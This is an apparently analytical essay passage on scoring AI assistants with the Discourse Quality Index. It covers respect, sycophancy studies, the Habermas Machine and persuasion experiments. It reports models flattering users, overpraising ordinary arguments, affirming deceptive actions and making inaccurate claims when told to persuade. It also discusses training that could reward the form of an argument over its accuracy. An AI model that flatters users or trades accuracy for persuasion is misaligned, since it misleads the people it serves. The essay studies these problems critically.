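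The same warning applies to assistants, because developers train them to be courteous to everyone. Courtesy in a reply therefore shows little about how the assistant has treated the user's argument. Some polite habits, such as hedging, can even harm a user who needs firm advice. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of what it calls social sycophancy, counts hedged and indirect language among the ways a model protects a user's "face", the image of herself that she wants others to accept. But *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that politeness can look like sycophancy and still be beneficial, so a developer who penalized everything that sounds deferential would also remove some good behavior.

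Respect is also different from agreement, and the codes do not always separate them. Syms got the top code for respecting the government's demand because he said he approved of it. Respect matters more when a speaker opposes a demand, since it is easy to speak well of a proposal one likes. Skipping speakers who support the only demand on the agenda deals with part of this problem, but as soon as there are two demands, praising the one she favors earns a speaker a 2. (Respect toward demands was also the one category that correlated negatively with the others in this debate.)

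In principle, Steenbergen and colleagues ask for respect toward demands only as long as people other than the speaker can see them as justified. The coding rules drop this condition, so a speaker who says only that a cruel proposal is cruel gets a 0.

### Listening

The DQI measures respect partly as a sign of listening, which is hard to observe because it happens in the listener's head. Scudder (2022), in *Measuring Democratic Listening*, argues that researchers have relied too much on responsiveness, judging whether people listened by whether they responded. This counts someone who heard an argument but chose not to answer as not having listened. Griffiths, for example, may have understood Syms and still dodged the question.

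Scudder proposes a Listening Quality Index that combines several existing and new measures. According to *Mapping and Measuring Listening in Public Communication Settings* (Choucair, 2025), the index draws on people's visible behavior in the discussion, listeners' reports, and speakers' reports about whether they felt heard. Scudder arranges the components in a lexical order, an idea she takes from Rawls, so a higher component counts only once the more basic ones are in place. For example, a warm manner could not make up for a failure to pay attention. The DQI's respect codes have no such ordering.

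Scudder's standard for listening is "uptake", which means giving due consideration to what others say. A listener can meet this standard and still reject all of it.

Such an index is hard to apply to an assistant. An assistant's own report that it carefully considered an argument is weak evidence, because training shapes that report too. Users can report whether they felt heard, but flattery may also make them feel heard. The coding therefore has to rely on how the assistant's text treats the argument, and a later version of the DQI captures this better than the 2003 codes. Choucair describes a category that Steiner introduced in 2012, "respectful listening", which records whether a speaker ignores others' arguments, distorts them, or engages with them correctly. Griffiths would probably be coded as distorting, since she turned a claim about progress into a claim about complacency. Calling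 an argument important would not improve the coding of a speaker who then misstated it.

### Whom an assistant should respect

In the Commons, the people whose arguments a member answered were usually in the room. Syms interrupted Griffiths when he disliked what she said about Conservative governments. An assistant usually talks with one person, and nobody who disagrees with that person is there to interrupt. The user, unlike the people under discussion, can also reward or punish the assistant through ratings. An assistant therefore has a much stronger incentive to respect its user than anyone else.

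The DQI gives little guidance on respecting the user as a person, because it leaves out personal respect. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a set of test conversations for assistants, offers a better definition. Under this definition, an assistant respects a user by acknowledging the feelings and circumstances she has shared, representing them accurately, and leaving her decisions to her. An assistant can do all three while telling her she is wrong.

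The 2003 category for respect toward groups is too narrow, because it covers only the people a policy would help. In a conversation about rent control, that means tenants. Landlords have needs and rights too, and the norm behind the category applies to social groups in general. The assistant should also state the arguments of absent opponents in a form they would accept as their own. The duties to respect groups, demands and counterarguments sometimes conflict, or seem to.

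Pulipaka and colleagues imagine a user who insists that the earth is flat and whose peers have just humiliated him for it. They want the assistant to say firmly that the earth is round and to be warm about the humiliation. Suppose the user also says that schools should teach the flat earth, which gives coders a demand to assess. An assistant behaves well if it says that the proposal would teach children something false and that it is sorry about how his friends treated him. But it scores 0 for respect toward the demand, because everything it said about the demand was negative. Calling the proposal thoughtful would raise the score to 2 but would be dishonest.

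Most false beliefs are harder to spot, and users often know things that the assistant doesn't. If a user says her town cancelled its night buses last month, she may well be right even though the assistant has no record of it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models defer to users' false claims through the same generally useful process that lets them revise their answers in light of new information. On their account, the process goes wrong when a model gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence for it warrants. They warn that training a model to defer less may also make it worse at learning from users who are right. Respecting a user's testimony should therefore mean treating it as evidence and giving it the weight it deserves.

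Suppose a user writes that the council should close a homeless shelter because homeless people are thieves. An assistant that discusses only the shelter's budget gets a 1 for implicit respect toward the group, since it has said nothing bad about homeless people, but it also leaves the insult unanswered. *ELEPHANT* calls this "accepting framing", which means adopting the assumptions in a question without challenging them. The assistant should say that the generalization is false, then address any reasonable worry behind the demand. If someone did steal the user's bicycle outside the shelter, it can acknowledge that and discuss lighting or policing. This respects her more than silence about the insult would, because it assumes she can distinguish a fear about crime from a claim about a whole group.

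Suppose a student asks an assistant for a speech against rent control. Scored as a debate speech, it would get a 0 for counterarguments if it ignored the well-known case for rent control. But one-sided speeches are normal in Parliament, where the other side answers them, and refusing to write one would be disrespectful to a student who has a legitimate use for it. The assistant can write the speech without insulting tenants' advocates or distorting their views. It can also answer their best argument, which would usually make the speech more persuasive. If the student wants no mention of the other side, the assistant can list the main objections separately. It should give the same help to a student who supports rent control, and AI laboratories test for this. The case would be different if the user planned to present the speech as a neutral briefing, because the audience would not know there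 was another side.

### How sycophantic assistants are

Sycophancy includes agreeing with false claims, giving in under pressure and praising poor work. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compares 11 models with people who gave advice. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. Two preregistered experiments had 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

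Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight newer models on 500 scenarios. In each, a language model plays a user who sends five messages and reacts to the assistant's replies. A language-model judge scores sycophancy separately from how well the assistant acknowledges the user. With an ordinary prompt, sycophancy failure rates on the scenarios that targeted it ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because the team built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test of only the first reply would miss most of them.

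A prompt telling the models to put accuracy first cut sycophancy sharply, in Gemini's case to 7.4%. But the models also became colder, and Gemini's rate of failing to acknowledge the user properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third prompt asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. With it, Gemini was sycophantic in 24.9% of scenarios, and none of the four models tested with it failed to acknowledge the user more often than before. The team had tuned this prompt against its own scoring rules, so it might help less on other tests.

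The evidence on praise is the most relevant to the one-positive-statement rule. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured whether models praise users more than their contributions deserve. They estimated how much praise was warranted from the quality of the contribution and the ability expected of such a user, so a child deserves more praise than an engineer for solving the same easy sum. Excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It was much more common when there was no clear right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 41.9% of moral arguments but only 1.3% of answers to economics questions, and moral arguments are much closer to what the DQI codes.

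The models also barely adjusted their praise to merit. From the least deserving tenth of cases to the most deserving, the praise GPT-5.4's users deserved rose almost 200-fold, but the praise they got rose only about fourfold. The models most often overpraised users by calling ordinary remarks insightful or nuanced. "You raise an important issue" is a milder compliment of the same kind, and if models give such compliments almost regardless of merit, we can infer very little from a code of 3 about how an assistant regards the argument. How much praise is too much is partly a matter of taste, though. Two experienced teachers who judged some of the responses without training agreed only moderately with the researchers, with an average kappa of 0.45.

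Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that asking users whether the assistant respected them favors the wrong assistants, which makes it a poor way to avoid the problems with coding rules. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, two sycophantic ones, and a baseline with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the objective persona ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the most sycophantic persona 8.7%.

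Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss a four-day week, content moderation and a ban on single-use plastics, each with one of the personas. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective persona's respect at 3.66 on average and the most sycophantic persona's at 4.47. They also trusted the objective persona less than the baseline, although its prompt included an instruction to stay respectful. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the tone, because the prompts changed both. A developer who trained on users' ratings of respect would have selected against the objective persona, the most accurate of the four. But the study measured accuracy and respect on different tasks, so it doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers.

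### Whether rewarding respect would increase sycophancy

None of these studies trained a model on the DQI's respect codes, so the answer must come from indirect evidence and the rules themselves.

One reason to expect more sycophancy is that each of the three categories gives its top code for a single positive statement, whether about a group, a demand or a counterargument. In many conversations, the only demands and objections are the user's own, so the easiest way to score well is to praise whatever she has just said. Training for warmth seems to have had a similar side effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmer models also became more sycophantic. The instructions for making responses warmer called for empathy, reassurance and validation, but also for preserving every factual detail.

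The category for counterarguments provides the best argument on the other side. Suppose a user wants to make the city's buses free and mentions that her brother worries about the lost revenue. A flattering assistant calls it a wonderful plan and scores 0 because it ignores the brother's concern. An assistant that recommends free buses but says the brother has raised a real problem scores 3. Flattering assistants avoid bringing up such problems, so the reward here works against flattery. The rule about demands also helps a little, since an assistant that simply endorses the user's only demand gets no code for respecting it.

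Two gaps weaken this argument. If the user mentions no objection and the assistant anticipates none, coders skip the category, so a flattering assistant can avoid the 0 by not raising objections. A developer could close this gap by telling the judge to treat well-known objections as already raised. The second gap is harder to close. Suppose the assistant recommends keeping the fares and the user objects. The counterargument is now hers, so the assistant gets a 3 for praising it, and the code encourages flattery.

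More praise would not necessarily mean more agreement with false claims. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise correspond to different directions in a model's activations. They could strengthen or weaken each one with little effect on the others. A model could therefore learn to compliment every objection and still hold its position. But they intervened on the activations directly, and training may not separate the behaviors as cleanly. Empty compliments are also sycophantic, even if the assistant never changes its answers.

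Rewarding the 2003 codes as written would probably increase praise, and its effect on false agreement is uncertain. Rewarding an accurate account of the other side's argument, as in Steiner's later category, seems safer than rewarding kind words about it. A developer could also score sycophancy separately and penalize it. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing an assistant's reply with new replies to the same prompt without the user's opinion. If the substance changes, the opinion was influencing the answer. In the paper, a reward fitted to AI feedback encouraged sycophancy. After sycophancy was penalized, the trained models depended much less on users' stated beliefs, including on topics outside the training data. A developer could test respect in a similar way, by attributing the same objection to the user in one prompt and to her opponent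 in another, and checking whether the assistant calls it important in both cases.

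## Constructive politics: the search for agreement

The last DQI category, constructive politics, records whether a speaker tries to bring the sides together. Steenbergen and colleagues score it from 0 to 2.

### The three codes

- 0, positional politics: the speaker sticks to her position and makes no attempt at compromise, reconciliation or consensus.
- 1, alternative proposal: the speaker makes a mediating proposal, but it belongs to a different agenda from the one under debate.
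- 2, mediating proposal: the speaker makes a mediating proposal that fits the current agenda.

Nobody in the 1998 debate on women's issues scored above 0, so the examples of the other two codes come from other debates. In 1996 the US House of Representatives debated an increase in the minimum wage. Representative Campbell, a Republican, opposed the increase but proposed raising the earned income tax credit, which tops up the incomes of low-paid workers. The House was not debating the tax code, so the proposal gets a 1. In November 1997 the House of Commons debated a bill to ban hunting wild mammals with dogs. Michael Foster, a Labour MP, strongly supported a ban but suggested an exemption to meet the grievances of Welsh sheep farmers. The exemption, which would still let people use dogs to flush foxes out of cover and then shoot them, gets a 2.

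A proposal coded 1 differs from one coded 2 only in falling outside the agenda. Campbell's tax credit might have done as much for low-paid workers as Foster's exemption did for farmers. The lower code makes some sense in a parliament, where members vote on the bill in front of them and an offer to do something else another day can be a way to defeat it. In a conversation with an assistant, nobody fixes the agenda, and good compromises often come from outside it. If two sisters are arguing over their late mother's house, an assistant might suggest dividing her savings unequally, which may settle the matter. A strict coder would give that suggestion a 1 if the sisters had asked only about the house.

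The codes also don't measure how much a proposal concedes or whether anyone accepts it, so Foster would have scored the same 2 for a token exemption. No code clearly fits a speaker who gives way. René Rhinow, for example, withdrew his proposal on freedom of language to keep the peace between Switzerland's language groups. He neither stuck to his position nor offered a mediating proposal.

### A category that did not vary

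All 56 speeches in the 1998 debate scored 0, which is informative about the debate as a whole. A researcher could compare it with one in which some speakers sought a compromise.

The coders agreed perfectly on this category, but they gave every speech the same code, so kappa is undefined. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), and when both coders use only one code, observed and chance agreement are both 1, which gives zero divided by zero. The debate therefore provides no evidence on whether two coders would agree about a harder case, such as Campbell's tax credit. It also can't show which speakers were more constructive than others, or whether constructive speakers give better reasons. Steenbergen and colleagues leave the category out of their index for this debate, because adding the same number to every speech wouldn't change the differences between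 speeches.

The same problem could easily arise with assistants. Ordinary requests for advice often involve nobody to reconcile, so nearly every reply that coders could score would get a 0. If the assistant's job is to mediate, nearly every reply would contain a mediating proposal and get a 2. In both cases the category would not distinguish a good assistant from a bad one. A useful test would need conversations in which a compromise is possible but the assistant could plausibly fail to find it.

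### A fact, a moral conflict and a negotiation

The codes assume a speaker who starts with a position of their own. Foster's proposal was constructive because he wanted a ban and was willing to accept something less. An assistant usually has no stake of its own in the dispute. It advises one person or mediates between several, and whether it should look for a compromise depends on what the dispute is about.

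The constructive politics code can reward a compromise between a correct position and a wrong one. Suppose the parents of an eight-month-old ask an assistant to settle an argument. The father wants to give the baby honey, and the mother wants to wait until the first birthday. The mother is right, because honey can cause botulism in infants. An assistant that suggests half a teaspoon at weekends gets a 2, because it has made a mediating proposal on the current agenda. An assistant that says to wait until the first birthday gets a 0.

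Agreement is also a poor sign that a group has found the right answer. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used language-model agents to replay 100 human groups' discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent was given the answer that one participant had held before the discussion. In two comparisons designed to make the scoring fairer, the agents reached full consensus more often than people did, by about 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode, but their consensus did not track accuracy. The exact gap is uncertain because the human consensus rate ranged from 24% to 57% depending on how Shao scored it, partly because about a fifth of the people never posted anything. Still, a developer who rewarded models for agreeing with each other would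 have little reason to expect more correct answers.

In a moral conflict, a compromise may fail to address the disagreement. Suppose a brother and sister disagree about whether the law should allow assisted dying. The assistant suggests allowing it only for people with less than six months to live, with the approval of two doctors. This may satisfy the sister if she worries about abuse, but not if she thinks that helping someone to die is always wrong. The assistant would do better to find out which she believes and, if the conflict is one of principle, to describe it accurately. That description would score 0 for constructive politics, or receive no code if it contains no demand.

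The category fits negotiations best. If two flatmates with unequal rooms ask how to divide the rent, a proposal to divide it by floor area deserves a score of 2. But an assistant often advises only one side. Suppose a landlord wants an extra £100 a month and the tenant's contract caps the increase at £40. An assistant that tells the tenant to offer £70 has made a mediating proposal, but she would pay £30 a month more than the contract allows. A compromise may also harm people outside the negotiation. Two rival bakeries could end a price war by agreeing to charge the same high prices, at their customers' expense. Habermas's principle requires that everyone affected could accept the outcome, but the score depends only on whether the speaker has made a mediating proposal.

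### How the Habermas Machine works

The closest thing to an assistant built to produce agreement is the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a caucus mediator, one who hears each party in private and then proposes something that all of them might accept. Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

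1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule under which near-identical candidates do not split the vote. The winner of this simulated election is the system's output.
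5. The system repeats the process to produce several statements, and the participants rank them in a real vote.
6. Each participant privately criticizes the winning statement. The system writes revised statements in the same way, now using the critiques too, and the participants vote again. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The second model is a reward model. The team trained it on earlier participants' rankings, broken down into pairs of statements. If the model assigns two statements rewards of a and b for a person, the predicted probability that she prefers the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for the first statement gives about 73%.

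The model that writes the statements learned by imitating statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The reward model played no part in that training and only chooses among the 16 candidates the writing model produces. This optimizes for the reward much less strongly than reinforcement learning would, because the system can pick the most agreeable of 16 ordinary statements, but the writing model does not learn to produce ever more agreeable ones. Even so, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, attributes most of the machine's success in winning endorsement to the simulated election that makes this choice.

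### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In one of them, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group wrote the group statements and could earn a bonus for every statement that the others preferred. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead over mediators who had some training but were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words to 105. Length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more after the team controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but did not find them fairer summaries of the opinions or more likely to include the minority's view.

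The critiques helped. In three cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. This might have been merely because they had put in more effort by then, so the team ran another experiment in which some revised statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

People's own opinions also moved closer together. The team measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides of a question, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in the first cohort the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, so the cause may be this kind of mediation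 rather than the AI itself. Even so, participants reported no change in their view in about 60% of cases.

The results on minorities are mixed. Using a numerical representation of the texts, the team estimated that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which matched the average size of the minority. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. But opinions shifted toward the majority overall, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

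The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions, and there was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of the questions. For example, the share of participants who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Opinion on Brexit did not move. Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts before they deliberate, but this one did not.

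### Endorsement as a reward

The machine's reward is predicted endorsement, meaning how much each participant is likely to agree with a statement. It does not use the DQI or any other coding scheme for discourse quality. The reward model had a secondary training task based on participants' ratings of quality, but those ratings are also opinions of the people whose agreement the model predicts. People may endorse a statement because its reasons are good, because it is vague, or because it repeats a mistake they all share. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine cannot check facts and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. If both parents had thought honey was safe for their baby, the machine could have written a statement saying so that both would endorse.

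In the 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might lead to short, bland statements with little content. They did not find this in groups of five, the largest they tested with the machine. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) provides some related evidence from a different task, in which people and language-model agents settle on shared expressions. Under some conditions the groups converged strongly, but on more abstract and less informative expressions. Choosing an expression differs from choosing a policy, so this result shows only that the worry is reasonable.

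The simulated election also depends on the model predicting everyone's preferences equally well. The follow-up notes that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If the model gets a person's ranking wrong, her vote is in effect miscounted, even though the voting rule treats all votes equally. The team suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

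Other critics object to the design itself. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández points out that participants write and vote alone, so they can't defend a view against a peer's objection. Palomo Hernández argues that a process without any such exchange is not deliberation. This seems right about the version the team tested, because participants criticized the group statements but were responding to a machine's summary rather than to each other.

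Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. On this interpretation, Habermas asks speakers to be open to agreement, but a discussion can succeed without reaching it, and any agreement must stay open to challenge. The machine, however, fails if it does not produce an agreement. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* raises similar concerns about the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe thinks that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation.

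The machine does not make agreement necessary. It always returns a statement, but participants can rate it low, and Tessler and colleagues describe its outputs as proposals that people may reject. A statement can also record agreement on one point and disagreement on another. Still, the system selects the statement it predicts people will endorse most. If a group would rather endorse a warm sentence about shared values than an accurate account of its conflict, the system will select the warm sentence.

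### Mouffe's objection and the reply

In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), the political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects consensus as an ideal for democracy. She argues that people hold conflicting values and that reason cannot settle every conflict between them. Somebody therefore has to decide when a discussion ends, and that decision always excludes some possibilities. She calls every consensus "a temporary result of a provisional hegemony", meaning that it reflects who has power at the time. People who present a consensus as what reason requires hide the exclusion and avoid responsibility for it.

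As Mouffe describes his position, Habermas concedes that some conflicts over how to distribute resources can only end in compromise, and that questions about how to live well fall outside rational public debate. But he thinks fundamental political questions are moral ones with rational answers. Mouffe denies this. She wants democracies to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Adversaries can compromise, but she regards compromises as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". She also thinks that too much emphasis on consensus makes people apathetic about politics, or drives their passions toward causes that democratic institutions cannot manage.

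Her objection applies to an assistant that habitually looks for the midpoint. Suppose a council is deciding whether to keep a youth service's budget or cut it by half. The midpoint is a cut of a quarter. If the side that wants cuts instead starts by demanding that the council close the service, the midpoint becomes a cut of a half, although nobody has given a new reason. An assistant that recommends the midpoint rewards that side for making a more extreme demand, while sounding neutral. A human mediator who makes this mistake affects one dispute, but a popular assistant could give millions of people the same idea of a reasonable compromise.

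Knops (2012) replies that Mouffe contradicts herself. Her claim that rational consensus is impossible is itself a universal claim, and she uses rational arguments to persuade people of it. Her own model also requires adversaries to agree on basic principles. This is a fair criticism of the claim that rational consensus is impossible in principle, but it is less effective against her point that agreements tend to leave someone out in practice. Mouffe also acknowledges that democracy needs some consensus on liberty and equality, but says people will always disagree about what these mean.

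A better reply is that constructive politics does not require unanimity. Steenbergen and colleagues ask speakers to seek mutually acceptable terms, which people can accept while still disagreeing. Foster offered his exemption without giving up his view that hunting with dogs was wrong, and a farmer could have accepted it without sharing that view. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) similarly describes the goal of deliberation on contested questions as mutually acceptable, well-reasoned conclusions, and notes that people can agree on a conclusion without sharing any reasoning. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) argues that people can keep their different values and preferences and still reach a meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how reasons bear on the options. Tessler and colleagues defend the Habermas Machine in much the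 same way, saying that participants may endorse a statement because it fairly records a "settled disagreement" and not because it matches their own view.

This reply answers the charge that seeking agreement means wanting everyone to think alike. It does not resolve the case of the baby and the honey, where terms that both parents accept could still be dangerous, or the case of the bakeries, where nobody asked the customers. The 2003 codes also don't fully reflect the reply, because they give no credit for recording a disagreement fairly.

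A developer who wants to use the category for assistants should therefore change it. The judge could skip the category when the dispute is about a fact that the evidence settles. In other disputes, the judge could give credit for an accurate account of what still divides the parties as well as for a compromise. It could also check whether people outside the conversation would accept the compromise. In the argument about assisted dying, the assistant could then score well by showing the brother and sister that they disagree about a principle, without proposing a law that she would still think permits killing.

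## Truth and sincerity, which the index does not score

A speaker can justify her demand, respect her opponents and propose a compromise while saying things that are false or that she does not believe. Neither the falsehood nor the insincerity would change her DQI codes, although Habermas's theory covers both. On his account, anyone who makes a serious statement implicitly claims that the facts in it are true, that the norms it relies on are right, and that she is being truthful about her own thoughts and wishes.

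### Why coders skip both

The index leaves out authenticity, the norm that covers sincerity, because coders would have to guess whether an MP's stated preferences are sincere or strategic. Steenbergen and colleagues expected such guesses to introduce a lot of error, possibly systematic. For example, coders might judge politicians they agree with to be more sincere. Steenbergen and colleagues suggest that coders instead record their impressions of a speaker's authenticity in notes that accompany the codes but do not affect them.

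Factual accuracy is not among the six norms. Difficulty of observation doesn't explain the omission, since a coder can often look up what a law says or what a policy cost. Steenbergen and colleagues mention a complaint by the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson that Habermas pays too little attention to the substance of arguments, and they again recommend taking notes. The best defense of the omission is that checking facts, like grading arguments, is the participants' job. Barbara Follett did this in the Commons debate when she corrected Michael Fabricant on the law.

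Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the council should require smoke alarms in rented flats. The assistant could reply, "Yes, it should. An alarm wakes sleeping tenants, which gives them time to get out, and it alerts the neighbors, who can call the fire brigade sooner." It could also reply, "Yes, it should. An alarm sprays water on small fires, which puts them out before they spread, and it filters the air, which lets tenants breathe while they escape."

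Both reasons in the second reply are false, and a landlord who believed them might not buy fire extinguishers. But both replies get the top code of 3 for level of justification, because each links two reasons to the demand. Both get a 0 for content because they mention tenants, a 1 for respect toward groups, and a 0 for constructive politics. Coders would skip the other two respect categories, since there is only one demand and no counterargument.

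### An argument with three premises

These omissions did little harm in research on parliaments. The argument that they matter more for assistants has three premises:

1. In human debate, the omissions are tolerable because nobody selected the speakers for their scores.
2. Training selects a model for its score.
3. Training is free to sacrifice whatever the score leaves out.

If all three are true, training on the DQI could teach an assistant to argue in good form without ensuring that it is accurate or sincere.

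The first premise is true in the narrow sense that MPs don't win seats by scoring well on the DQI. But voters, journalists and party leaders do reward members who sound reasonable and well prepared, and party discipline can require members to defend policies they privately oppose. Over a career, this probably selects for some of the same appearances that the DQI records. The pressure is much weaker and less precise than training, but it means the absence of selection can't be the only reason the omissions are tolerable in Parliament. Members' opponents also benefit from exposing their false claims, and the official record makes this easier.

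The second premise depends on how the developer uses the score. Evaluating a model does not change it, but a developer who scores ten versions of an assistant and releases the highest-scoring one still selects for the score, though less strongly than by training on it. A developer could also train on the DQI together with a penalty for false claims, so that the training accounts for accuracy.

Under the third premise, nothing prevents training from reducing accuracy, but that doesn't mean it will. Training is likely to reduce an unscored quality only if doing so raises the score, or if something else that raises the score also reduces that quality. An assistant gains nothing by inventing reasons to require smoke alarms, because there are plenty of good ones. But if there is only one good reason for a demand, inventing a second raises the code from 2 to 3.

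### Experiments on persuasion and accuracy

The most relevant evidence on the third premise comes from research on persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues, and a randomly chosen prompt instructed it to use a particular strategy, such as telling stories or supplying facts and evidence. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

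Hackenburg and colleagues then used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

A basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 percentage points. The prompt to supply information was the most effective of the eight and moved them by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt. Prompts that produced more checkable claims generally persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

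Accuracy was 81% across all claims, but the information prompt lowered it sharply in the most persuasive models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with this prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that, under the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, models would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%.

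One part of the study resembles selecting a model for its score. The team trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a user's mind. At each turn, an open-source model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The third premise would lead us to expect this small drop, because the reward did not include accuracy. When the team instead trained the models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion did not change significantly. Optimizing for one quality therefore doesn't always reduce the ones left out.

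It is unclear why accuracy fell. False claims may be more persuasive, or models may make more mistakes when they try to state many facts. Hackenburg and colleagues find some evidence for the second explanation. When they told one model to use made-up information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, so this was a weak test. If the second explanation is right, training for persuasion doesn't favor false claims, but it does nothing to prevent them.

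The DQI would probably create less of this pressure, because its level code stops rising after two complete justifications, while a persuader can keep gaining from further claims. A persuasive claim also differs from a complete inference, so the numbers don't apply to the DQI.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), bears on the first premise because it tested whether listeners notice false claims. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations. AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than elite debaters, and 4.1 points more persuasive after the debaters had practiced against it. Its lead over these debaters disappeared when the team limited it to human speed and message length. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number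 of accurate claims explained 75%.

Listeners were almost unable to detect inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The number of claims predicted persuasion among human persuaders too, so politicians are probably similarly tempted to say more than they can support. If listeners can't filter out falsehoods, accuracy in Parliament probably depends heavily on opponents who challenge them, but an assistant talking privately with one user has no opponent to do this.

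Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so these results don't show that persuasive AI has to be inaccurate. The effect of AI also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who rated their attitudes again after a median of ten months.

A developer could account for accuracy by having a judge check the facts in a justification before giving it credit. The automated fact-checking in the 2025 experiments suggests that this is feasible for many claims, and such a check would easily catch the claim about alarms that spray water. It would be less useful for predictions, such as how many drivers would switch to free buses.

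### The facsimile problem

Even if everything an assistant says is true, it may not have reached its recommendation by reasoning. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) call this the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. They distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving those answers based on the morally relevant considerations. Training data includes the standard moral dilemmas and much commentary on them, so models can often give a good answer by reproducing what people have written.

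The DQI is particularly vulnerable to this problem because it codes the form of a justification, which is the easiest part to imitate. Flechtner makes the same point about AQuA, the automated score. An MP who reads out a party briefing can also score well without having thought about it, but somebody in the party presumably has.

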